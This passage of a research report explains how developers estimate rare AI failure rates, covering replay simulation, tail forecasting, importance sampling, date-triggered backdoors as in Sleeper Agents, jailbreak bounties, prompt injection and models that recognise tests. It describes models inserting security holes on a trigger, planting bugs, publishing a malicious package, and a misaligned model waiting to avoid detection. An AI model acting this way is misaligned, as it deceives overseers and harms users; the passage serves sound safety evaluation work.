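Agent runs are much harder to replay than conversations. A single run can involve hundreds of commands, each relying on files and services that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the developer wants to predict.

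Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the agent's tools. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI staff, using conversations with GPT-5.4 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5. When the agent issued a command, the simulator made up a plausible response. It could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only versions of network services. It could also actually run some commands inside the copy.

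To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulation left out the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulation included all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 was also the simulator, and the team had refined both sets of instructions over eight rounds, so a different judge might have noticed more.

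OpenAI has used the method in several later releases. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called it "still experimental" and acknowledged that some estimates had significant biases. OpenAI couldn't fairly check those forecasts in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) because the simulation had changed too much. This is a serious gap, since being able to check forecasts against outcomes is one of the main reasons to use the method.

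The GPT-5.6 card has one useful comparison between replays and real use. The replays indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real use inside OpenAI showed increases of a similar size.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported replays of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the tasks are independent, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Neither model was flagged at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the absence of such flags rules out only rates above one in 18,000 tasks, even with a perfect monitor.

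The simulations had also become easier to spot. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, took Astra's simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time. Written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of Astra's replays, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, so some of Astra's good behaviour may not carry over to real work. These two percentages are hard to compare because the original runs came from a mix of models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) still includes deployment simulation among the company's current methods.

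### A version for outside researchers

Only the developer has access to its users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use public ones instead. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less.

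In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), replays of public conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations were years older than the behaviour. But errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they contained little that resembled a long task with tools.

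An outside researcher also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, and the forecasts for concealed uncertainty worsened most. WildChat seems good enough for roughly comparing chatbots, but poor for predicting how agents will behave.

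### How rare a new failure the audit could find

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misalignment above a certain rate, and they calculated in advance what rate their audit could detect. They assumed the audit would find any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any that occurred above that rate.

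Dividing the 5% equally among ten types leaves 0.5% for each. The detection threshold is therefore the rate θ at which a failure has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times in *N* samples:

P(fewer than 10 occurrences in *N* samples at rate θ) = 0.05/10 = 0.005

By the Poisson formula, this requires an average of about 20 occurrences. With about 700,000 samples, the threshold is therefore 2.86 per 100,000, or about one in 35,000. The table shows how much each requirement adds.

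| Requirement, with a 5% total chance of a miss | Average occurrences needed | Lowest detectable rate with 700,000 samples | Samples needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One occurrence of one failure type | 3.0 | 1 in 234,000 | 3.0 million |
| One occurrence of each of ten types | 5.3 | 1 in 132,000 | 5.3 million |
| Ten occurrences of one type | 15.7 | 1 in 45,000 | 15.7 million |
| Ten occurrences of each of ten types | 20.0 | 1 in 35,000 | 20.0 million |

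Finding a one-in-a-million failure by this standard would take about 20 million samples, nearly 29 times as many as the study had. Most of the increase over the rule of three comes from requiring ten occurrences, which is sensible when auditors don't know what they are looking for. But the assumption that the audit always catches a failure with ten examples has been tested only on calculator hacking. If the audit recognised only half the examples and still needed ten, the requirement would double to 40 million samples.

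The 700,000 samples were real GPT-5.4 conversations from after the release, so the threshold applies to that later check, not to what could have been detected beforehand. If the replays before release used about 200,000 conversations, the same standard would have guaranteed detecting only new failures more common than one in 10,000.

These rates are also per turn. If each session has ten turns, finding a failure that occurs once in a million sessions would take about 200 million replays by the paper's standard.

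OpenAI's announcement gives a different limit, warning that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. It doesn't explain the number, which probably comes from the sample size. Most of the samples contained about 200,000 conversations, so a behaviour at that rate would appear once per sample on average. Sheahan and Carroll reason this way about WildChat, where they describe one event in 100,000 samples as the lowest rate they could estimate. If OpenAI's figure has the same origin, estimates become unreliable at about that rate, because more than a third of such samples would contain no example.

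Williams and colleagues say the method is unsuited to very rare disasters. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely and then correcting for the bias. But if a failure depends on a tool or ability that the old model didn't have, there may be no past conversation that would provoke it.

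## Estimating rates too low to observe

Live cohorts and replays usually record one answer to each query. If that answer is harmless, the developer can't tell whether the model would fail on the same query once in 50 attempts or once in 50 billion. Newer methods try to measure that failure probability directly, and one uses it to forecast failures across far more queries than the developer has tested.

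### Rare answers and rare queries

A failure rate of one in a million can arise in two ways. The model may give a harmful answer to any ordinary query once in a million attempts, because it chooses its words partly at random. Or it may always give a harmful answer to one unusual query in a million. In both cases, a cohort needs 3 million independent sessions to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

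Sampling many answers to the same query helps reveal a rare failure only if that query can produce it. Suppose a developer takes 1,000 queries and samples 10,000 answers to each, or 10 million in all. If every query carries the same one-in-a-million risk, about ten of those answers will be failures. If only one query in a million can cause a failure, there is a 99.9% chance that the 1,000 queries include none of that kind, in which case more answers to the same queries won't reveal the failure. The developer would need more queries, and more varied ones.

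In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model produces the behaviour each time it answers that query. The overall failure rate is the average elicitation probability across all queries.

Many queries have a chance of failure somewhere between one in a million and certainty. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

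Small changes in wording also mattered. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, and the estimated elicitation probabilities often shifted by several orders of magnitude. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had an estimated probability of about one in a million with the model Phi-4, while its worst paraphrase had a probability of 19%. A developer that measured only the original wording, however precisely, would have badly misjudged the risk from people who worded the request differently.

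### Forecasting the worst queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, wanted to forecast the highest elicitation probabilities among a large number of queries from those in a small test. They first measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. A query that elicits the behaviour once in a million attempts scores −2.63, and one that elicits it half the time scores 0.37.

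The next step relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share of queries above a high score falls roughly exponentially as the score rises. If S is that share, its logarithm follows a straight line:

log S ≈ aψ + b

Here a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

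Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints this last equation with the wrong sign in front of b, although the step before it is correct. Converting Q(n) back into a probability gives the forecast, e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and the fitted line has an a of −5.68 and a b of −19.52. The forecasts are then:

| Number of queries, n | Q(n) | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds |
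|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

The first two rows describe queries that the test could contain, and the other three are extrapolations. If the line holds over the whole range, the average elicitation probability is about 1.3 in a million. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would then have a 0.13% chance of revealing the failure, but a million queries after release would have a 74% chance of producing it at least once.

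The same line predicts that only one query in 2.4 billion would make the model fail more than half the time. Nearly all the failures in this example would therefore be rare answers to queries that the model usually handles safely. But more than 90% of the estimated failure rate comes from queries too rare to expect in the test, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the line staying straight.

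### How well the forecasts did

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a version of Claude write up to 100,000 queries asking how to make each one. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not had safety training. Sampling enough answers would have been too expensive, so for each query they calculated the probability that the model would give one specific harmful sentence. They used the probabilities from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

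Across all those settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The paper's more prominent figure, 86%, applies to forecasts that extrapolated misuse from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. For the average to be that high, the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or about 3,000-fold. Some of the true probabilities were so small that an error of this size would make no practical difference, but a developer can't count on that.

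Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it 72% of the time, and its underestimates tended to be larger.

Two further tests were closer to real use. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether any included a key piece of harmful information. About three-quarters of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of producing that information. The other test used 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those a company might write for a sales or medical assistant, and multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding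 shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such behavior were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A model's answer to such a question may not match what it would do as an agent.

The longest of these forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a service's billion daily sessions means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend that far, but they haven't tested this because they would need the true elicitation probabilities of up to a billion queries. They also drew both the test queries and the later ones from the same source, but real users and attackers adapt to a new model.

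### Why the forecast can be too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the errors in this method by source into a rank term, a curvature term and an occupancy term.

The rank term is the noise from fitting only ten points. With 1,000 test queries, the method treats the highest score as one that about one query in 1,000 exceeds. On the logarithmic scale of the fit, the highest score is on average further out than that, so the forecast scores rise too quickly. If the tail really is straight, a forecast for the worst of 100 times as many queries as the test contains gives, on average, the score expected from the worst of 460 times as many. This overprediction is consistent with the low share of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found. Assigning positions to the ten scores differently can remove the bias, but the noise remains.

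The curvature term appears when the tail isn't straight. The forecast is too high if the highest scores level off and too low if they climb faster than the line.

The occupancy term is the most serious for safety. It arises when the test includes no queries from a rare and dangerous group. In the worked example, suppose one query in 50,000 uses an unusual phrasing that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of them. The line would still predict an elicitation probability of about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000 queries, although on average two of those queries would have a probability of one in two. The actual failure rate would be more than eight times the forecast.

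Underprediction also occurs with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages that WildChat's creators had marked as toxic and forecast the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecasts for the riskiest prompts were too low for every model. The method usually overpredicts, but that tendency therefore can't be relied on as a safety margin.

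They argue that a better forecasting formula can't fully solve this problem, because a model's behaviour on common queries may reveal little about its behaviour on rare ones. They therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a set of queries at random into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for real use. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the larger set, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it.

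A model could become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, training without safeguards reduced the forecast error but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore let each score influence the training only in the direction that would lower its risk. With that restriction, the squared forecast error fell about 60-fold in the password game (roughly eightfold for the typical error) and 14-fold in a simulated maze with traps. The worst-case risk also fell in both.

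The gain was smaller with real toxic prompts, where a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the training sets included the kinds of query used in the tests. Nobody has shown that such training makes forecasts accurate for a kind of dangerous query that the developer hasn't thought of. A model might also learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password after the first word of its reply, since the score covers only that word. Schwarzer and Niekum checked about 8,000 longer replies from each of the larger models and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before.

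### Importance sampling

Forecasts of this kind need accurate elicitation probabilities, which are slow to measure by plain sampling. A developer needs about 30,000 answers to a query for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure at least once. Wu and Hilton (2024) describe the general problem of estimating such probabilities efficiently in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They point out that a sample with no failures can't distinguish a probability of one in 10 billion from one that is another 10 billion times smaller.

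"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" is the starting point for most of the recent work. It estimates how often a small model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of one) when the input is random and the model always picks the most likely token. One of the methods it tests is importance sampling, which statisticians have long used for rare events. This method samples from a source that produces the event more often, then corrects the estimate for the difference.

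For example, suppose a model fails once in a million answers to some query, and the developer makes an altered copy that fails in 10% of its answers. If every failing answer is 100,000 times likelier from the copy than from the original, each one counts as 1/100,000 of a failure:

1,000 answers from the altered copy × 10% = 100 failures

100 failures × 1/100,000 ÷ 1,000 answers = 1 in a million

Plain sampling would take millions of answers. In practice the correction differs from answer to answer. If p(x) is the probability of answer x from the original model, q(x) is its probability from the copy, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the estimate from k answers is:

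failure rate ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The developer can calculate p(x) and q(x) by running each model over the finished answer and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. Outside researchers usually can't do this with a commercial model because they don't have access to those probabilities.

Angell and colleagues made the altered copy by activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. For harmful requests, they used a pattern that makes the model less likely to refuse. They kept the copy close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities, or by switching back to the original after the first part of an answer. They matched the estimates from plain sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models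 would flatter users or invent facts, and importance sampling did at least as well as plain sampling in every comparison.

These estimates were checked against 10,000 plain samples per query. A failure with a rate of one in 10,000 would appear only once on average in that many samples, so the reference values are rough at such low rates. The method also gave estimates too low to confirm by sampling, including one of five in a trillion.

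Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered copy fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original has two ways of failing, each with a probability of one in 2 million. The copy produces the first in 10% of its answers and the second only once in 10 million. In 1,000 answers the developer will almost certainly see only the first kind, and will report half the true rate with no sign that anything is missing. If the second kind appeared once, its weight would be 5, which would raise the estimate to about one in 200.

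Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to avoid this by training the copy. They adjust its weights to make the event more likely, and limit the training when the corrections become too uneven. The training needs a smooth measure to guide the copy towards the event, but no examples of the event. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (about 2.6 billion).

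The results were easiest to verify in the setting that concerned whether particular tokens appeared in the output. There, for events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training is included. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates were off by no more than a factor of about 16, on average. An estimate of one in a billion that could be 16 times too low is still useful to a developer who wants to rule out a rate of one in a million.

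### Extrapolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), also start with a less safe version of the model, but they use the range between that version and the original. They tested Qwen 3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and a version with the internal direction associated with refusing removed. At each token, they blend the two models' raw scores for the possible next tokens, using a setting α where 0 gives the unsafe version and 1 gives the original.

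They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate, the share of answers that comply with a harmful request, falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. They measure the rate at settings where compliance is below 50% but common enough to observe, then extend the line to α = 1. For example, if compliance were 10% at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the line would predict a rate of one in 100,000 for the original model.

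The method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling in a test of how well each could separate requests that the model would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it wouldn't. Pernice and Aranguri ran this test on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. A method can rank requests well and still be wrong about their rates, so the result doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates are.

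It also outperformed importance sampling on this task, but the importance sampling used the unsafe version without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues made to keep the altered copy close to the original. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observation and might not hold elsewhere. The estimate would be too high if compliance fell suddenly near the original model, and too low if it levelled off there.

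### Methods that search towards the failure

Another group of methods reaches a rare event through a series of more likely steps. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cut off a model's text partway through and let the model write a new ending. They accept or reject each new version using a rule that favours the property they are looking for, then correct for that preference afterwards. They used this method to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, would write text that was very hard to read.

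With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, making small changes to existing text reached text orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could. Some of the strangest stories repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, although the model gave them a fairly high probability. The estimates for the rarest text might still change substantially with a longer run. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the same approach found no events rarer than about one in 100,000, because small changes seldom lead to an entirely different kind of failure.

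In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) revisit Wu and Hilton's problem for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They search among a small model's internal activations in stages, using a stricter threshold at each stage to keep only the cases closest to producing the target token. If a tenth of the cases passed each of nine stages, the estimated probability would be one in a billion.

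The earlier importance sampling methods often found no example of the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero. Another earlier method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. When underestimates and overestimates counted equally, Parulekar and Liu's own method did best on two of three models and about tied for best on the third. When underestimates counted far more, the method that overestimated did best, so a developer worried about a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer it.

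In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model, with no altered copy or extra training. They repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the failure, judging by the model's internal representations. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety-related tasks with both small and large models.

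| Study | Models | What it estimated | Reported gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five safety-trained chat models | Harmful answers, flattery, invented facts | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Qwen 3 4B | Which harmful requests the model ever accepts | Up to 30 times fewer samples |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | Verifiable properties of the output | Over 800 times as efficient for the rarest events in one setting |
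| Dorman and colleagues | TinyStories-8M | Hard-to-read or improbable stories | Events orders of magnitude rarer for the same number of tokens |

The 800-fold gain is for events that a simple program can check. For behaviour that would worry a developer, the demonstrated gains are 10- to 30-fold, on single answers from models much smaller than the leading ones.

### What the savings are worth to a cohort

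For a one-in-a-million failure, a 30-fold saving would reduce the samples needed from 3 million to 100,000, which would make an expensive test routine. The saving might not hold at that rate, because Pernice and Aranguri's test used 100,000 attempts per request, too few to reliably identify such a rare failure. The saving also applies only to a behaviour the developer can recognise, on queries it already has.

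These methods don't help with failures the developer hasn't thought of, because someone has to choose which behaviour to make more common in the altered copy and tell the grader what counts as a failure. A cohort can still reveal an unforeseen failure by chance or through a user's complaint.

They also can't replace a wide range of queries. Suppose a developer knew the exact elicitation probabilities of 100,000 randomly chosen queries, and none was above one in 10 million. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 100,000 of all queries could still have a higher probability, and the model might fail on those every time. The 95% upper bound on the overall failure rate would be about one in 33,000, the same as after 100,000 ordinary sessions without a failure. In general, if n random queries all have elicitation probabilities of at most t, the bound is about:

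t + 3/n

More sampling per query can reduce t, but reducing 3/n requires more queries. Wu and Hilton's version of importance sampling searches for rare inputs, but it requires the exact probability of every input. A developer can calculate those probabilities for an artificial distribution, but not for what real people will type.

To estimate a rate below 3/n, the developer has to assume something about the queries it hasn't seen, such as the straight line that Jones and colleagues use. A cohort could supply good data for that forecast because its queries come from real users of the new model, and Jones and colleagues suggest small beta tests as a source. The developer could take a random sample of the cohort's queries, estimate each query's elicitation probability for each known failure, and fit the line to the ten highest scores for that failure.

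This would use sessions that contained no failures. A query that went well but had a one-in-50 chance of going wrong is evidence of risk, but an ordinary count of failures treats it the same as a perfectly safe one. With 500 samples for each of 1,000 queries, the developer would need 500,000 answers for each kind of failure, compared with 10 million if it took 10,000 plain samples per query. It could reduce the number further by dropping queries early if they clearly won't be among the top ten. Unlike deployment simulation, this method would show how close the model had come to failing.

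The developer should take at most one query from each user, so that the ten highest scores don't all come from one person's nearly identical requests. The forecast would still not account for contexts missing from the cohort.

A developer could check the forecast as the release expands in stages. It could fit the line to 1,000 queries from the first stage, predict the highest scores among 100,000 from the next, and then measure them. If the scores were much higher than predicted, the first sample might have missed a dangerous group of queries. Jones and colleagues propose a similar use in monitoring, where the developer keeps updating the forecast as new queries arrive. Even if the forecast were accurate at 100,000 queries, extending it to a billion would still be a long extrapolation.

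Failure rates will be harder to estimate for long agent runs than for single answers. The correction in importance sampling multiplies the ratios of the two models' probabilities for every token, so small differences build up. If the probabilities differed by 1% in the same direction at each of 1,000 tokens, the correction would differ from 1 by a factor of about 21,000, and a few answers could dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations by simulating the user's replies, but they tested only single answers from models that don't reason before responding.

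Making failures more common can also be dangerous, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out. To estimate how often an agent deletes databases, a developer would run a copy altered to delete them, and would have to keep that copy away from real systems. The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show that such isolation can fail.

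## Failures that no random cohort can bound

Every bound so far assumes that later sessions come from the same process as the observed ones. That process includes the users, the model, its tools and the state of the world. A random cohort is a fair sample of use during the trial, but the process can later change. A new event can set off a failure, people can start searching for failures, or the model can behave differently once the trial is over.

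### Triggers that have not occurred yet

On December 31, 2008, Microsoft's 30-gigabyte Zune music players froze around the world. Their software calculated the year by repeatedly subtracting the length of a year from a count of days. It continued while more than 365 days remained, but in a leap year it subtracted 366 only if more than 366 remained. On the last day of 2008, exactly 366 remained, so the software looped forever without subtracting anything. The player had been on sale since November 2006, and 2008 was its first leap year.

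Suppose a million of these players had run every day for two years without failing. By the rule of three, those 730 million player-days would have given an upper bound of one failure in 240 million, but on the day of the bug every player failed.

If w is the share of later sessions in which the trigger is present, and q is the failure rate when it is, the bound becomes:

later failure rate ≤ (1 − w) × 3/n + w × q

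This resembles the bound for missing contexts, but here w was zero for everyone during the trial, so even a perfectly random cohort provides no information about q. If the trigger is a date, w becomes 1 when that date arrives, and the bound is then q, which could be anything up to 100%.

Adding users to a trial doesn't make it more likely to reveal a failure triggered by a date, because all users reach that date together. A 30-day trial has about a 2% chance of including a given day that comes once every four years, however many users it has. Gradual release doesn't limit the damage either if the date arrives after the last stage, because every user is then exposed at once.

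Language models can have date triggers too. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the problem better. A cohort whose prompts all said 2023 could have run for any number of sessions without exposing the behaviour. The researchers planted the trigger deliberately, so the experiment does not show how likely such behaviour is to arise by accident.

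Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) tried a subtler trigger in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. They trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after the models' training data ended. Ordinary safety training removed this behaviour more easily than behaviour tied to simpler triggers, at least in the fairly small models they tested.

A new tool can also trigger a failure. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update describes a model that the company trained, as a test of its auditing, to introduce bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same external memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, although audits had caught the misaligned models in three earlier exercises. Internal use wouldn't have revealed it either, because staff weren't using models in a way that would trigger it, but a new memory tool could have suddenly changed that. Anthropic's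 monitoring did detect the behaviour once it occurred.

A developer can test for the triggers it thinks of. Setting a Zune's clock forward to December 31, 2008 would have exposed the bug in a single test, and changing the year in a prompt takes almost no effort. Testing for an unexpected war or a tool that nobody has built is much harder. Williams and colleagues list world events and new third-party tools among the changes that could make their replays unrepresentative, and they warn against assuming that their forecasts would hold if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded.

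### People who search for failures

Ordinary users' sessions sample the average failure rate, but an attacker looks for the query most likely to elicit a failure, learns from each refusal, and can share whatever works.

Suppose ordinary users would send a certain wording once in 100 million sessions, and it makes the model fail half the time. A cohort of 3 million sessions has a 1.5% chance of showing that failure. If the cohort shows no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in a million, which is correct for the people in the trial. After full release, an attacker finds the wording and posts it online, and users copy it into one session in 10,000. A service with a billion sessions a day would then have 50,000 failures a day, or one in 20,000 sessions, which is 50 times the bound.

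Attackers can also retry. If a query works once in 1,000 attempts, a script that sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so a low failure rate per attempt does little to stop a persistent attacker. Extreme-value forecasts don't solve this problem, because attackers keep inventing queries unlike those in the test set.

Trusted early users reveal little about these failures. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that had little reason to trick the model into helping with a crime and could lose access if they tried. The self-selection factor s is infinite for any kind of misuse that nobody in the cohort attempts. Anthropic's staff are a limited substitute. The company acknowledges that their everyday use may be less varied and less adversarial than its test scenarios.

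Some attacks come from someone other than the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping that another person's agent will read and follow them. Even a cohort made up entirely of honest users can be exposed. But attackers have little reason to target a model that only a few hundred people are using, so these attacks may become common only after full release.

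Unlike a cohort, paid attack testing and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each weakness they find, measure how much skilled effort it takes to make the model fail. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version of a system meant to block help with dangerous weapons. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that worked on most of the forbidden questions. Anthropic then opened a later version to the public for about a week as an eight-level challenge. In roughly 3,700 hours of attempts, four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

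If hours of attack were like independent sessions, the first result would have given an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. But the hours aren't independent, because attackers learn as they go, and attackers also vary widely in skill. The two systems also differed. An unclaimed bounty is still useful evidence that a particular group can't carry out the attack in the time allowed, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

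Standard attack tests are useful for comparing models, but they can't be used to predict how often hijackings will happen, because that also depends on how many people try and what new attacks they come up with. For example, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which suggests it was harder to hijack than its predecessors with the attacks in that benchmark.

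### Models that recognise tests

A model might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Current models can recognize many tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also measured how often it had reasoned during the original task about how it was being overseen or graded.

| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
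|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI's private question set | 98.89% | 0.84% |

The model often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people informally testing ChatGPT or asking for help with schoolwork.

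*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts from evaluations and public records of real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random one of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

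Both studies got their labels by asking a model directly, so the labels show what it can recognise, not how often it would consider unprompted whether it was being evaluated. Williams and colleagues measured the unprompted rate separately. In 26.8% of the tests for scheming, but only 0.018% of real conversations, GPT-5.2's reasoning revealed that it thought it was being evaluated. Li and colleagues also found that the ratings depended on which model wrote the transcript. Every judge tended to rate Claude's transcripts as more realistic, and regenerating the last few messages didn't remove the effect. Replays keep an older model's earlier replies, so they could contain similar clues.

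Suppose a model misbehaves only in sessions it classifies as real use. If it recognises 98.9% of tests, only about 110 of 10,000 clean tests could have revealed a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate in real use then weakens from one in 3,300 to about one in 37. In a cohort of 10,000 real sessions, the model would misclassify about 540 as tests, leaving 9,460 informative ones, so the bound would barely change.

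Live trials have a major advantage over tests, which a model may recognize. Anthropic describes monitored internal use as inherently immune to this problem. But a model could also tell real sessions apart. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic separated pervasive misalignment, which affects a broad range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which is narrow enough for testing to miss. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or an opportunity to gain a great deal. A trial with limited permissions might never offer such an opportunity.

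Thinking that a session is a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation during the incident in which it published a malicious package on PyPI. Anthropic later reran parts of the session with stronger clues that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Test results can therefore overstate or understate how dangerous a model is in real use, and the developer may not know which.

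### A model that waits

A model could also recognise real use and still behave well for strategic reasons. Anthropic considered this possibility in its April risk update. To avoid being caught, a model with harmful goals might do nothing, or act only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months after public release. Its good behaviour would then not be enough to show that it was safe.

Bayes' theorem shows why a longer trial might not help:

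odds after the trial = odds before × P(clean trial if the model is waiting) / P(clean trial if it is safe)

If a waiting model produces only clean sessions, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the model was waiting should still think so after 10 billion clean sessions.

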